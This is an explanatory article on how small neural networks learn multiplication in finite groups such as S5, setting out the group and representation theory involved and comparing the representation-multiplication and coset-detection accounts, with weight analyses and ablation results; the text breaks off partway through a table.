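# How neural networks learn to multiply in finite groups: the representation and coset explanations

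## The task, the network, and the group theory needed

Group multiplication is a small test problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a neural network's weights how the network reaches its answers. A finite group is a finite set with a rule for multiplying any two of its elements, and the rule can be written out in full as a table. Researchers train a network on part of the table until it also gets the rest right, then ask what it computes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains the computation using representations, which replace group elements by matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines the same kind of network and explains it using cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*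 (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then proposes one circuit to account for both findings.

The universality hypothesis, which motivated the question, holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features (the quantities a network tracks internally) and similar circuits (the connected weights that compute them). If it is true, an explanation of one small network should also apply to other networks, including the large ones people use.

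Much of the earlier work analyzed a single small model and hoped that other networks would learn similar solutions. Chughtai and colleagues argued that if they don't, researchers may be wasting much of their effort, and should work directly on the models they care about or build tools to automate the analysis. Groups are well suited to testing this because there are infinitely many of them, they pose closely related tasks, and the representations a solution could use are all known, so researchers can check which ones each network has learned. The 2023 paper found mixed evidence. The networks all used solutions from the same family, but different networks used different members of it.

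### The task and the network

The input is a pair (x, y) of group elements, and the correct output is their product xy. Order matters because xy and yx differ in many groups. The main test case is S5, the group of the 120 permutations of five objects, whose multiplication table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

Each group element enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of 120 numbers with a 1 in that element's position and 0 everywhere else. These vectors all differ from one another equally, so the input carries no information about the group's structure. Two separate embedding matrices, one for the left input and one for the right, each turn their input's vector into 256 numbers. A linear layer maps these 512 numbers to 128 hidden units, or neurons, and each neuron applies a ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. An unembedding matrix then turns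 the 128 results into 120 logits, one score for each candidate output z, and the network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

This description has some slack in it. No nonlinearity stands between the embeddings and the linear layer, so the matrices on each side multiply together into one, and all that a given neuron receives from x is a single number. Call it w_l(x), and call the corresponding number for the right input w_r(y). Let w_u(z) be the weight from that neuron to the logit of z. The whole network is then

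f(z | x, y) = Σ w_u(z) · ReLU[w_l(x) + w_r(y)],

where the sum runs over the 128 neurons and each neuron has its own w_l, w_r and w_u. Wu and colleagues write the forward pass this way, with an extra bias for each output that the 2023 network lacked.

A list of 120 weights, one per group element, is equivalent to a function that assigns a number to each element. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* when setting up a variant of the task. Each neuron therefore amounts to three functions on the group, and for S5 the network's behaviour depends on 128 × 3 such functions, or 46,080 numbers in all. Explaining the network means saying what these functions are and why their combination peaks at z = xy.

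The quantity in the square brackets is the neuron's preactivation. It is a sum of one term for x and one for y, so the two inputs don't interact until the ReLU is applied. Without the ReLU, the network could not always score the correct answer highest, because the score for z would have the form F(z, x) + G(z, y). For a fixed x, the product xy runs through every group element exactly once as y varies, and likewise for a fixed y. Averaged over the whole multiplication table, the correct answer's score would therefore equal the average score of all candidates, which is impossible if the correct answer always scores highest. Much of the later dispute is about what the ReLU accomplishes when it is applied to the preactivation.

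### Training and grokking

Chughtai and colleagues trained their main network on 40% of the S5 table, or 5,760 pairs, and tested it on the other 8,640. They trained for 250,000 epochs, each a single update on the full training set, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if the gradient of the training loss keeps offsetting the shrinkage. They chose 128 neurons because smaller networks often failed to generalise. When they repeated the S5 experiment with hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons, size had no noticeable effect on which representations the successful networks learned.

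They also trained networks on six other groups: S6, the 720 permutations of six objects; A5, the even permutations of five objects; two cyclic groups, which amount to addition modulo 113 and 118; and two dihedral groups, the rotations and reflections of polygons with 59 and 61 sides. For each of the seven groups, they used four random seeds in both the network described above and a one-layer transformer, plus another 50 seeds for S5 in the simpler network. Stander and colleagues copied the setup for S5 with 128 runs, and trained 100 more networks on S6 with 256 neurons each. The disagreement between the two teams therefore can't come from a difference in task or architecture.

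The networks show grokking, which means they fit the training pairs early, perform badly on the held-out pairs for a long time, and then suddenly improve. In the main S5 run of 2023, the network memorised its training pairs within about 2,000 epochs. Training and test loss then stayed flat until roughly epoch 87,000, while the total size of the weights fell. Test loss dropped between then and epoch 120,000.

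Chughtai and colleagues interpreted the flat stretch as a period of hidden progress, in which weight decay favoured a general solution that did the same job as the memorised one with smaller weights. To test this, they deleted the parts of the hidden layer that they attributed to the general solution and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss rose during the flat stretch, so the network was coming to depend on those parts well before test performance improved. The sudden drop in test loss was observed directly, but the account of the stretch before it depends on their explanation of what the general solution is. A network that gets all 8,640 unseen pairs right after grokking has learned something other than a list of memorised answers.

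### Permutations, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element e (multiplying by e changes nothing) and an inverse g⁻¹ for every element g. For example, the group S3 consists of the six permutations of three objects, and the product xy means performing y first and then x, as with functions. Let r send 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and let s swap 1 and 2. Then rs swaps 1 and 3, while sr swaps 2 and 3.

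Every permutation is a product of swaps of two objects. Different sequences of swaps can give the same permutation, but their lengths are either all even or all odd, and this determines the permutation's parity. In S3, e, r and r² are even and the three swaps are odd. Parity multiplies like a sign, so an even permutation times an odd one is odd, and the product of two odd permutations is even.

A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group. One example is H₃ = {e, s}, the set of permutations that leave object 3 in place. Multiplying every element of H₃ on the left by a fixed element g gives a left coset, gH₃. For example, rH₃ = {r, rs} contains exactly the two permutations that send 3 to 1. Multiplying on the right gives a right coset, such as H₃r = {r, sr}, which contains the two permutations that send 2 to 3. The left cosets of a subgroup are all the same size, never overlap, and together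 fill the group, and the same is true of the right cosets.

In S5, let H_i be the subgroup of the 24 permutations that fix object i. It has the structure of S4, the group of all permutations of four objects, since the other four objects can move freely among themselves. H_i has five left cosets of 24 elements each, and each of them has a plain description: the permutations that send i to j, for j = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The right cosets of H_i are the sets of permutations that send j to i. (Stander and colleagues multiply permutations by rearranging positions, which reverses the order of a product, so their left cosets are right cosets here and vice versa.)

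The subgroups H₁ to H₅ each fix a different object. They are conjugate, which means that any one of them can be written as gHg⁻¹, where H is any other and g is some element of the group, so they all have the same structure. If g sends i to j, then gH_ig⁻¹ = H_j, because g⁻¹ sends j to i, the element of H_i keeps i fixed, and g sends i back to j. Multiplying on the right by g gives gH_i = H_jg, so the set of permutations that send i to j is both a left coset of H_i and a right coset of H_j. There are 25 such sets in S5, one for each choice of i and j. Every permutation lies in exactly five of them, one for each object, and those five determine it.

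S5 has 156 subgroups. One of them, A5, the subgroup of the 60 even permutations, is normal, which means that its left and right cosets coincide. It has two cosets, the even permutations and the odd ones, and the cosets of x and y determine the coset of xy. The only other normal subgroups of S5 are the whole group and the subgroup that contains only e, so the H_i are not normal. Suppose x sends 5 to 2 and y sends 5 to 3. Then xy sends 5 to wherever x sends 3, and knowing that x sends 5 to 2 tells us only that x doesn't send 3 to 2. The cosets of x and y that record where each sends 5 therefore don't determine the corresponding coset of xy. A mechanism that multiplies permutations by keeping track of cosets has to use different cosets for the two inputs.

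### Representations and characters

A representation assigns each group element g a d × d matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). Multiplying group elements then corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The dimension of the representation is d. S3 has two representations of dimension 1: the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element, and the sign, which assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.

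Permutation matrices give a larger example. We write the three objects as the basis vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let P(g) be the matrix that permutes these vectors as g permutes the objects. Its entry in row j and column i is 1 if g sends object i to object j, and 0 otherwise.

This representation splits into a one-dimensional piece and a two-dimensional piece. Every P(g) fixes the all-ones vector (1, 1, 1), because permuting equal coordinates changes nothing, so P acts as the trivial representation on the line through that vector. Every P(g) also maps the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1) to itself. This plane consists of the vectors whose coordinates sum to zero, and it carries the two-dimensional piece. The projections of the three basis vectors onto the plane are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and S3 acts on the plane as the triangle's rotations and reflections.

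| Element | Sends 1, 2, 3 to | Parity | Action on the triangle | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1, 2, 3 | even | none | 2 |
| r | 2, 3, 1 | even | rotation by 120° | −1 |
| r² | 3, 1, 2 | even | rotation by 240° | −1 |
| s | 2, 1, 3 | odd | reflection that keeps corner 3 | 0 |
| rs | 3, 2, 1 | odd | reflection that keeps corner 2 | 0 |
| sr | 1, 3, 2 | odd | reflection that keeps corner 1 | 0 |

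The two-dimensional piece does not split further, because no line in the plane is mapped to itself by all six symmetries. A representation that cannot be split is called an irreducible representation, or irrep. Every representation of a finite group splits into irreps, and a finite group has only finitely many of them. S3 has three: the trivial representation, the sign representation and the two-dimensional triangle representation.

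The trace in the last column is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The function χ(g) = tr ρ(g) is called the character of the representation ρ. Three facts about characters matter later.

The character is largest at the identity, where it equals d. Applying ρ(g) enough times gives the identity matrix, so the d eigenvalues of ρ(g) are complex numbers of absolute value 1. The character χ(g) is their sum, which equals d only if all of them are 1. Hence χ(g) = d exactly when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. A representation is faithful if it gives different elements different matrices, and in that case χ(g) = d only at g = e. The triangle representation is faithful, but the sign representation is not, since its character reaches its maximum of 1 at every even permutation.

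The character also takes the same value on g and on hgh⁻¹ for any h, because tr(ABA⁻¹) = tr B. For permutations, it therefore depends only on the cycle structure, that is, on how many objects stay fixed, how many swap in pairs, how many rotate in threes, and so on.

Finally, characters of different irreps are orthogonal. For real characters, this means that multiplying their values element by element and adding up over the group gives 0. For the sign and the triangle in S3, the sum is 1·2 + 2·(1·(−1)) + 3·((−1)·0) = 0. The same sum for a character with itself equals the size of the group if the irrep stays irreducible over the complex numbers, as all those of S3 and S5 do. Orthogonality lets a researcher measure how much of each character is present in a network's logits without the other characters affecting the estimate.

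### The irreps of S5

The triangle construction also works for five objects. The 5 × 5 permutation matrices act on vectors with five coordinates, and removing the all-ones direction leaves the four-dimensional space of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. S5 acts on this space by the standard representation. The five basis vectors have projections b₁, …, b₅ in this space. Each b_i has squared length 4/5, and any two different ones have inner product −1/5, so they are evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, as the triangle's corners are on a circle. The matrices of the standard representation permute these projections, so if g sends i to j, then ρ(g)b_i = b_j.

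Its character χ(g) is the number of objects g fixes, minus one, because the trace of a permutation matrix counts the fixed objects and removing the all-ones direction subtracts 1. Blair (2009), in *Character table of S5*, uses this formula to check that the representation is irreducible. The sum of χ(g)² over the 120 elements is 120, and it would be larger if the representation were reducible.

S5 has seven irreps, one for each cycle type. Groupprops' *Linear representation theory of symmetric group:S5* lists their characters as follows, with the number of permutations of each type in brackets.

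| Irrep | identity (1) | one swap (10) | two swaps (15) | 3-cycle (20) | 3-cycle and swap (20) | 4-cycle (30) | 5-cycle (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sign | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| standard | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| standard × sign | 4 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| five-dimensional, (3,2) | 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| five-dimensional, (2,2,1) | 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
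| six-dimensional | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The dimensions in the first column are 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Their squares sum to 120, the size of the group. For every finite group, the squared dimensions of the irreps over the complex numbers sum to the group's size. The labels (3,2) and (2,2,1) are ways of writing 5 as a sum, which mathematicians use to name these irreps. All the irreps of dimension above 1 are faithful, so any one of them distinguishes all 120 permutations.

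Multiplying each matrix of the standard irrep by the permutation's sign gives the other four-dimensional irrep, and the two five-dimensional irreps are related in the same way. The six-dimensional irrep comes from the action of the standard irrep on the six pairs of its four axes, and multiplying it by the sign gives the same irrep. The construction of the (2,2,1) irrep resembles that of the standard one. S5 contains a subgroup of 20 permutations, F20, which has six left cosets. Left multiplication by a group element permutes these cosets, and removing the all-ones direction from the resulting 6 × 6 permutation matrices leaves the five-dimensional (2,2,1) irrep.

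### The group Fourier transform

The weights of each neuron are functions on the group, and irreps give a natural way to decompose such functions. Each entry of ρ(g), such as the one in row 1, column 2, is a number that depends on g, so it is also a function on the group. An irrep of dimension d has d² entries, so the irreps of S5 provide 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 functions. With a suitable choice of axes, these functions are all orthogonal. Since a function on S5 is a list of 120 numbers, any such function can be written as a weighted sum of these 120 orthogonal functions.

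The group Fourier transform finds the amounts. In the convention of He and colleagues, the coefficient of a function ν at the irrep ρ is the d × d matrix

ν̂(ρ) = (1/|G|) Σ ν(g) ρ(g⁻¹),

where |G| is the number of elements and the sum runs over the group. The inverse formula puts the function back together:

ν(g) = Σ d · tr[ν̂(ρ) ρ(g)],

with one term for each irrep. (Stander and colleagues use ρ(g) in the first formula, ρ(g⁻¹) in the second, and move the factor 1/|G|, which changes nothing of substance.) Each term in the second sum is the component of ν in one irrep. Because the components are orthogonal, their squared sizes add up to the squared size of ν, so it makes sense to speak of the percentage of a neuron's weights that lies in, say, the standard irrep. For random weights the expected share is d²/|G|, which for the standard irrep of S5 is 16/120, about 13%. A trained neuron with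 nearly all its weight in one irrep is far from what chance would produce.

Consider the function that equals 1 if g sends i to j and 0 if it does not, so that it marks one coset of H_i. It is an entry of the permutation matrix, and splitting the basis vectors into their all-ones part and their projections b_i and b_j gives

[g sends i to j] = 1/5 + b_j · ρ(g)b_i,

where ρ is the standard irrep. If g does send i to j, the inner product is 4/5 and the total is 1. If not, it is −1/5 and the total is 0. Apart from a constant, then, the marker of a coset lies wholly in one irrep. A neuron whose weights record where x sends object i and a neuron whose weights record a combination of entries of ρ(x) may hold the very same 120 numbers, which is how two research teams could look at the same weights and describe them so differently.

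For cyclic groups all of this reduces to something more familiar. The cyclic group of n elements is the numbers 0 to n − 1 under addition modulo n, like hours on a clock. Its irreps over the complex numbers all have dimension 1: for each frequency k from 0 to n − 1, ρ_k(g) = exp(2πikg/n). The requirement that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y) is just the rule that exponents add. With real numbers only, the frequencies k and n − k combine into one 2 × 2 matrix, the rotation by the angle 2πkg/n, whose entries are cos(2πkg/n) and ±sin(2πkg/n). Splitting a real function into irreps then means writing it as a constant plus a sum of cosines and sines, the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. For n = 113 there is one constant and 56 frequencies with a cosine and a sine each, which makes 113 functions for 113 numbers. (An even n adds one more irrep, which alternates between 1 and −1.)

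Nanda and coworkers had already found cosines and sines of this kind, at a few frequencies, in networks trained on addition modulo 113. Chughtai and colleagues recognised them as matrix entries of irreps and tested whether networks trained on S5 would also contain the matrix entries of its irreps.

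## The view that networks multiply representation matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks work by "converting group composition to matrix multiplication", a phrase from the abstract of the workshop version, *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory*. Since a representation ρ satisfies ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), multiplying the matrices of the two inputs gives the matrix of the correct answer, and the network then only has to identify which group element that matrix belongs to. They called the algorithm "group composition via representations", or GCR, and knew of no earlier description of it.

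### The three steps of GCR

For a representation ρ of dimension d, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Look up the d × d matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. Give each candidate z the score tr(ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)), which equals the character χ(xyz⁻¹).

An example is the triangle representation of S3 with x = r (the rotation by 120°) and y = s (the reflection that keeps corner 3 fixed). The product of their matrices is the matrix of rs, the reflection that keeps corner 2 fixed. For z = rs, multiplying this product by ρ(z⁻¹) gives the identity matrix, which has trace 2. For the other two swaps the result is a rotation with trace −1, and for the three even permutations it is a reflection with trace 0. The correct answer, rs, therefore gets the highest score.

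Steps 1 and 3 suit a network of this kind. An embedding can store the entries of ρ(x) as weights. The trace in step 3 is the sum of ρ(xy)ᵢⱼ · ρ(z⁻¹)ⱼᵢ over all rows i and columns j. For a given candidate z, the numbers ρ(z⁻¹)ⱼᵢ are fixed, so the unembedding can store them as weights, and the whole step is linear.

Step 2 is harder because it multiplies numbers that depend on x by numbers that depend on y, and the network can only do this with the ReLU. Chughtai and colleagues argued that GCR is natural for a network, though it looks elaborate to a person. Networks are very good at multiplying activations by fixed weights, and GCR needs only one step that multiplies activations by each other.

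### Why the correct answer scores highest

The proof depends on an upper bound for characters. The d eigenvalues of ρ(g) all have absolute value 1, so for a real representation their sum χ(g) is at most d, and it equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1.

Because the group is finite, some positive power of ρ(g) is the identity matrix, so ρ(g) is diagonalisable. If its eigenvalues are all 1, it must then be the identity matrix. Hence χ(g) = d exactly when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. This argument needs the group to be finite, since the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) also has both eigenvalues equal to 1 but isn't the identity. Its kth power has rows (1, k) and (0, 1), so no positive power of it is the identity, and it can't belong to a representation of a finite group.

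Let g = xyz⁻¹. The correct answer z = xy gets the highest possible score, d, because it makes g the identity. A wrong answer z ties with it exactly when ρ(z) = ρ(xy), which never happens if ρ is faithful. With the sign irrep of S5, all 60 permutations with the same parity as xy tie.

A network can also run GCR for several irreps at once and add the scores with positive weights. The correct answer maximises every term, so it maximises the sum, and a wrong answer ties with it only if it ties in every irrep the network uses. Several irreps can therefore identify the correct answer together even if none of them is faithful. For addition modulo 118, for example, the rotation with frequency 2 gives z and z + 59 the same matrix, and the irrep that alternates between 1 and −1 only separates even numbers from odd ones. Since z and z + 59 differ in parity, only one answer has the highest score when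 the network uses both irreps.

### Modular addition as the cyclic case

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They described its method with trigonometric identities, and Chughtai and colleagues recognised it as GCR on a cyclic group.

Let w = 2πk/n, so that the irrep of frequency k sends g to the rotation by the angle wg. Multiplying the matrices of x and y gives a matrix whose first column is

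cos wx cos wy − sin wx sin wy = cos w(x + y),

sin wx cos wy + cos wx sin wy = sin w(x + y).

Nanda and colleagues found that the transformer uses these identities. In a cyclic group, xyz⁻¹ is x + y − z, and a rotation by the angle θ has trace 2 cos θ. The score in step 3 is therefore 2 cos w(x + y − z), which peaks when z equals x + y modulo n. The logits in the 2023 transformer have the same form, apart from the factor of 2.

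That network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with this sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the parts of the logits that the sum leaves out had slightly raised the loss.

Since 113 is prime, any one of these frequencies is enough to tell all 113 answers apart, but the highest-scoring wrong answers get about 0.998 times the score of the correct one. These wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding several cosines gives the correct answer a clear margin.

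### The sign circuit, neuron by neuron

All three steps are easy to see in the weights in one case, the sign irrep. Its matrices are single numbers, 1 or −1, so step 2 only has to multiply two signs. Stander and colleagues, who otherwise reject GCR, agree that the networks do this. Every model they trained had at least two neurons devoted to the sign. They describe the circuit in terms of the two cosets of A5, the even and odd permutations, but the calculation is the same.

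Let s be the sign of x and t the sign of y, so that the product xy has sign st. A neuron can add or subtract s and t and apply a ReLU, which allows four kinds of sign neuron:

| x | y | ReLU(s + t) | ReLU(−s − t) | ReLU(s − t) | ReLU(t − s) | Sign of xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| odd | odd | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| even | odd | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| odd | even | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

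Each kind of neuron is active for only one combination of parities. If it is silent, the product is still uncertain: of the three combinations that silence ReLU(s − t), two give an even product and one an odd product. All four kinds together settle the matter:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st.

When s and t are ±1, the first neuron can be written without a ReLU, as (1 + s + t + st)/2. Changing the sign of s, t or both gives the other three. Adding the first two neurons cancels the terms in s and t alone, which are useless for the answer, and leaves 1 + st. The last two likewise add up to 1 − st, so the difference between the two sums is 2st.

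The 2023 appendix gives this formula with only plus signs. This must be a mistake, because the sum of all four would then be 2 for every input. The same appendix reports that the outgoing weights of the last two kinds have the opposite sign to those of the first two, which supplies the missing minus signs.

The main S5 network had seven sign neurons: two each of ReLU(s + t), ReLU(−s − t) and ReLU(s − t), and one of ReLU(t − s), which seems to have served in two copies of the calculation. The outgoing weights were proportional to sign(z⁻¹) for the first two kinds and to −sign(z⁻¹) for the other two. Together, the neurons added a multiple of st · sign(z⁻¹), the sign character of xyz⁻¹, to the logit of z, as GCR predicts.

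This works because s and t are always 1 or −1. The four neurons compute |s + t| − |s − t|, which equals 2st for those values but not for arbitrary numbers. When s and t are both ½, for example, the neurons compute 1, but 2st is ½. Chughtai and colleagues compared the circuit to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its two input bits differ, and noted that the circuit doesn't multiply numbers in general.

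Wu and colleagues found that two neurons are enough if the network has an output bias, a constant that it adds to each logit. For signs, |s − t| = 1 − st, so

sign(z) − sign(z) · [ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(t − s)] = sign(z) · st.

The first term doesn't depend on x or y, so the bias can supply it. More generally, the first pair of neurons can have weight c₊ and the second pair weight c₋, with a bias of (c₋ − c₊) · sign(z). The total is then (c₊ + c₋) · sign(z) · st. Equal weights make the bias zero and give the 2023 circuit, while c₊ = 0 gives the two-neuron version.

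### Multiplying larger matrices

The standard irrep calls for far more arithmetic. Written out entry by entry, the product of two 4 × 4 matrices contains 64 products of a number from ρ(x) and a number from ρ(y). Chughtai and colleagues observed that most of the entries in their representation matrices were 0, 1 or −1. Four ReLU neurons with a bias can multiply such numbers, since for these values

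st = ReLU(s + t − 1) + ReLU(−s − t − 1) − ReLU(s − t − 1) − ReLU(t − s − 1).

The neurons in their own networks had no bias. They expected these networks to multiply imperfectly, leaving some by-products in the hidden layer, and to use a more efficient scheme than 64 separate multiplications. They did not trace that scheme neuron by neuron, and Wu and colleagues later objected that this left the ReLU step unexplained.

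Neurons that square their input avoid this difficulty, because two of them can compute the product of any two numbers using st = ¼[(s + t)² − (s − t)²]. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) built exact solutions from such products. For the standard irrep of S5, there are 64 products to compute, so 128 squaring neurons are enough to carry out all of GCR.

Marchetti and colleagues also proved that when a large enough set of these neurons is restricted to one irrep, the training loss (squared error, in their setting) reaches its minimum only if the terms that don't involve both inputs cancel. With one-hot inputs, the remaining output is proportional to GCR's character score. A network with one hidden layer can therefore multiply representation matrices exactly, and with squaring neurons this is the best use it can make of an irrep. Judging whether the ReLU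 networks come close to this requires examining their weights and activations.

### The logits of the main S5 network

GCR predicts that the logits are sums of characters. Chughtai and colleagues could test this without looking inside the network. There are 120³ = 1,728,000 logits, one for each choice of x, y and z. They subtracted the average logit for each input pair and then, for each irrep, computed the cosine similarity between the logits and the corresponding values of χ(xyz⁻¹). They called this the logit similarity. It was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the other four nontrivial irreps.

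Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so the squares of the similarities can be added. Their sum is 0.588 + 0.259 = 0.847, which matches the reported 84.8% of the logits' variance up to rounding. Two fixed patterns therefore explain most of the variance in 1.7 million logits. Using only these patterns as logits lowered the test loss by 70%, so the network's correct answers don't depend on the other 15% of the variance. The origin of that 15% was later disputed.

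The similarities also give the relative weights of the two characters in the logits. Both characters have the same norm, so the logits contain about 0.66 units of the sign character for each unit of the standard one. With the standard character alone, the correct answer scores 4 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, score 2. The sign character adds 0.66 to the correct answer and subtracts 0.66 from those wrong answers. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then the ones that differ by a 3-cycle, at 1.66, against 4.66 for the correct answer. Adding the sign character therefore increases the correct answer's lead from 2 to 3, even though the sign irrep could not solve the task by itself.

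The sign character appeared in the logits around epoch 250 and the standard character around epoch 50,000. Both appeared long before the test loss began to fall sharply at epoch 87,000.

### The weights and the neurons

If the network looks up representation matrices, its weights should consist of their entries. Chughtai and colleagues combined each embedding with the linear layer behind it and measured how much of the result lay in each irrep:

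| | Sign | Standard | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left input | 6.95% | 93.0% | 0.00% |
| Right input | 6.95% | 93.0% | 0.00% |
| Unembedding | 9.58% | 84.5% | 5.96% |

Random weights would have about 1% of their variance in the sign irrep and 13% in the standard one. The input matrices could have had rank 120, with columns pointing in 120 independent directions. Their rank was only 17, with one direction for the sign irrep and 16 for the entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrix. This is strong evidence that the network uses these two irreps. It is weaker evidence of what the network does with them, because any algorithm built from the same functions would produce the same 17 directions.

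The neurons divided just as cleanly, into seven sign neurons, 119 standard neurons, and two that were never active. A neuron that received the standard irrep from one input also received it from the other, and passed its output mainly to the standard part of the logits. The map from the sign neurons to the logits had 99.9% of its variance in the sign irrep, and the map from the standard neurons had 93.4% in the standard irrep. A later paper by He and colleagues proved that training drives each neuron to a single irrep in networks with squaring neurons.

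What matters most for GCR is whether the hidden layer contains ρ(xy), since this is the quantity that step 2 has to produce. To find out, Chughtai and colleagues treated each neuron's activation as a function of the input pair and measured how much of its variance the entries of ρ(x), ρ(y) and ρ(xy) could explain:

| | ρ(x) | ρ(y) | ρ(xy) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign neurons | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.00% |
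| Standard neurons | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The equal thirds for the sign neurons follow from the formula (1 + s + t + st)/2, in which s, t and st have the same weight. In the standard neurons, the product accounts for only about a ninth of the activity. Most of the rest comes from the matrices of the two inputs, which pass through the ReLU without being combined.

The ρ(xy) part is small, but it contains the whole matrix. Chughtai and colleagues projected the activations onto the functions that the entries of ρ(xy) span, then found a change of basis that turned the result into the 16 entries of the standard matrix, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. For the sign irrep the match was exact. They could not recover the matrices of any irrep that the network had not learned. The low error shows that the hidden layer contains every entry of ρ(xy), but not that the neurons multiply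 accurately, because the projection had already removed everything else from the activations.

Step 3 is also visible in the weights. The trace of a product of two 4 × 4 matrices multiplies each entry of the first by one entry of the second and adds the products with equal weight. Chughtai and colleagues rewrote the unembedding so that its inputs were the entries of ρ(xy) and its outputs the entries of ρ(z⁻¹). The resulting matrix had the sparse, uniform pattern that this sum requires.

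### Deleting and replacing parts of the computation

A network can contain a pattern that doesn't affect its answers, so Chughtai and colleagues also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss again. The intact network had a test loss of 2.38 × 10⁻⁶, compared with ln 120, or about 4.79, for a network that gives all 120 answers equal probability.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
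|---|---|
| Remove the standard ρ(xy) directions from the hidden layer | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign ρ(xy) direction from the hidden layer | 0.0009 |
| Remove the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
| Remove the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
| Remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |
| Keep only the part of the unembedding outside the 17 directions | 4.80 |

Without the standard component, the network does worse than uniform guessing. Without the sign component it still does well, but the loss rises several hundredfold, as expected of an irrep that only widens the correct answer's lead. Removing the ρ(x) and ρ(y) directions from the hidden layer leaves the loss unchanged, even though they make up over three quarters of the standard neurons' variance. Removing the 12% remainder does not raise the loss either.

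Chughtai and colleagues also ran the opposite kind of test, keeping what GCR describes and discarding the rest. Limiting the unembedding to its 17 directions reduced the loss by 12%. Replacing the neurons' contributions with the true entries of ρ(xy) reduced it by 70%, to 7.00 × 10⁻⁷. The hidden layer therefore behaves as if it computes these matrices with slight noise.

They tracked the same quantity during training by computing a "restricted loss", the loss when only the ρ(xy) part of the hidden layer is kept. This loss started to fall before the test loss did, so the component that GCR identifies was already useful while the network as a whole still failed on unseen pairs. They made similar measurements on the other groups and random seeds and concluded that all their networks used GCR.

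These tests are strong evidence that the main network's answers depend on ρ(xy) and that it scores candidates by something close to a sum of characters. They are less direct evidence that it computes ρ(xy) by multiplying matrices, which Chughtai and colleagues showed in full only for the sign.

Their appendix also records an observation that GCR doesn't explain. They plotted the embeddings of the 120 permutations with t-SNE, a method that arranges points in a plane so that similar ones lie close together. The permutations formed clusters, each a coset of a 12-element subgroup. The subgroup changed from run to run, and because t-SNE involves randomness, they could not tell whether the pattern was meaningful.

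## The view that networks sort elements into cosets

Cosets also appeared in individual neurons. Stander and colleagues found, as Chughtai and colleagues had, that each neuron's weights lie almost wholly in one irrep. They then plotted the number that a neuron receives from each of the 120 left and 120 right inputs. Each neuron had only a few distinct values on each side, and the value depended only on which coset of some subgroup contained the permutation. McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, report the same pattern for dihedral groups, with exact or approximate cosets.

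The value from x depends on x's right coset of a subgroup H, and the value from y depends on y's left coset of a subgroup conjugate to H. Stander and colleagues derived the coset circuit from this pattern. The input weights store which cosets x and y belong to. Each hidden neuron combines the two to detect whether xy lies in one particular coset, and the unembedding gives the highest logit to the only permutation that fits all the results.

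### How one neuron detects a coset

The sign circuit works because A5 is normal. The other subgroups the networks use are not normal, but conjugate pairs of them have a weaker property that is enough for their circuits to work.

Stander and colleagues give the example of a neuron that uses H₁ for the left input and H₅ for the right. A right coset of H₁ contains all the permutations that send some object j to 1, and a left coset of H₅ contains all the permutations that send 5 to some object i. If x sends j to 1 and y sends 5 to i, then xy sends 5 to x(i), which is 1 exactly when i = j. The two cosets therefore determine whether xy is in the coset that H₁ and H₅ share, which consists of the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1.

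The neuron only has to detect whether i equals j, and it does so by subtraction. Its left value is 6 − 2j, which gives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and its right value is 2i − 6, which runs from −4 to 4. The preactivation is the sum, 2(i − j):

| | y sends 5 to 1 (−4) | to 2 (−2) | to 3 (0) | to 4 (2) | to 5 (4) |
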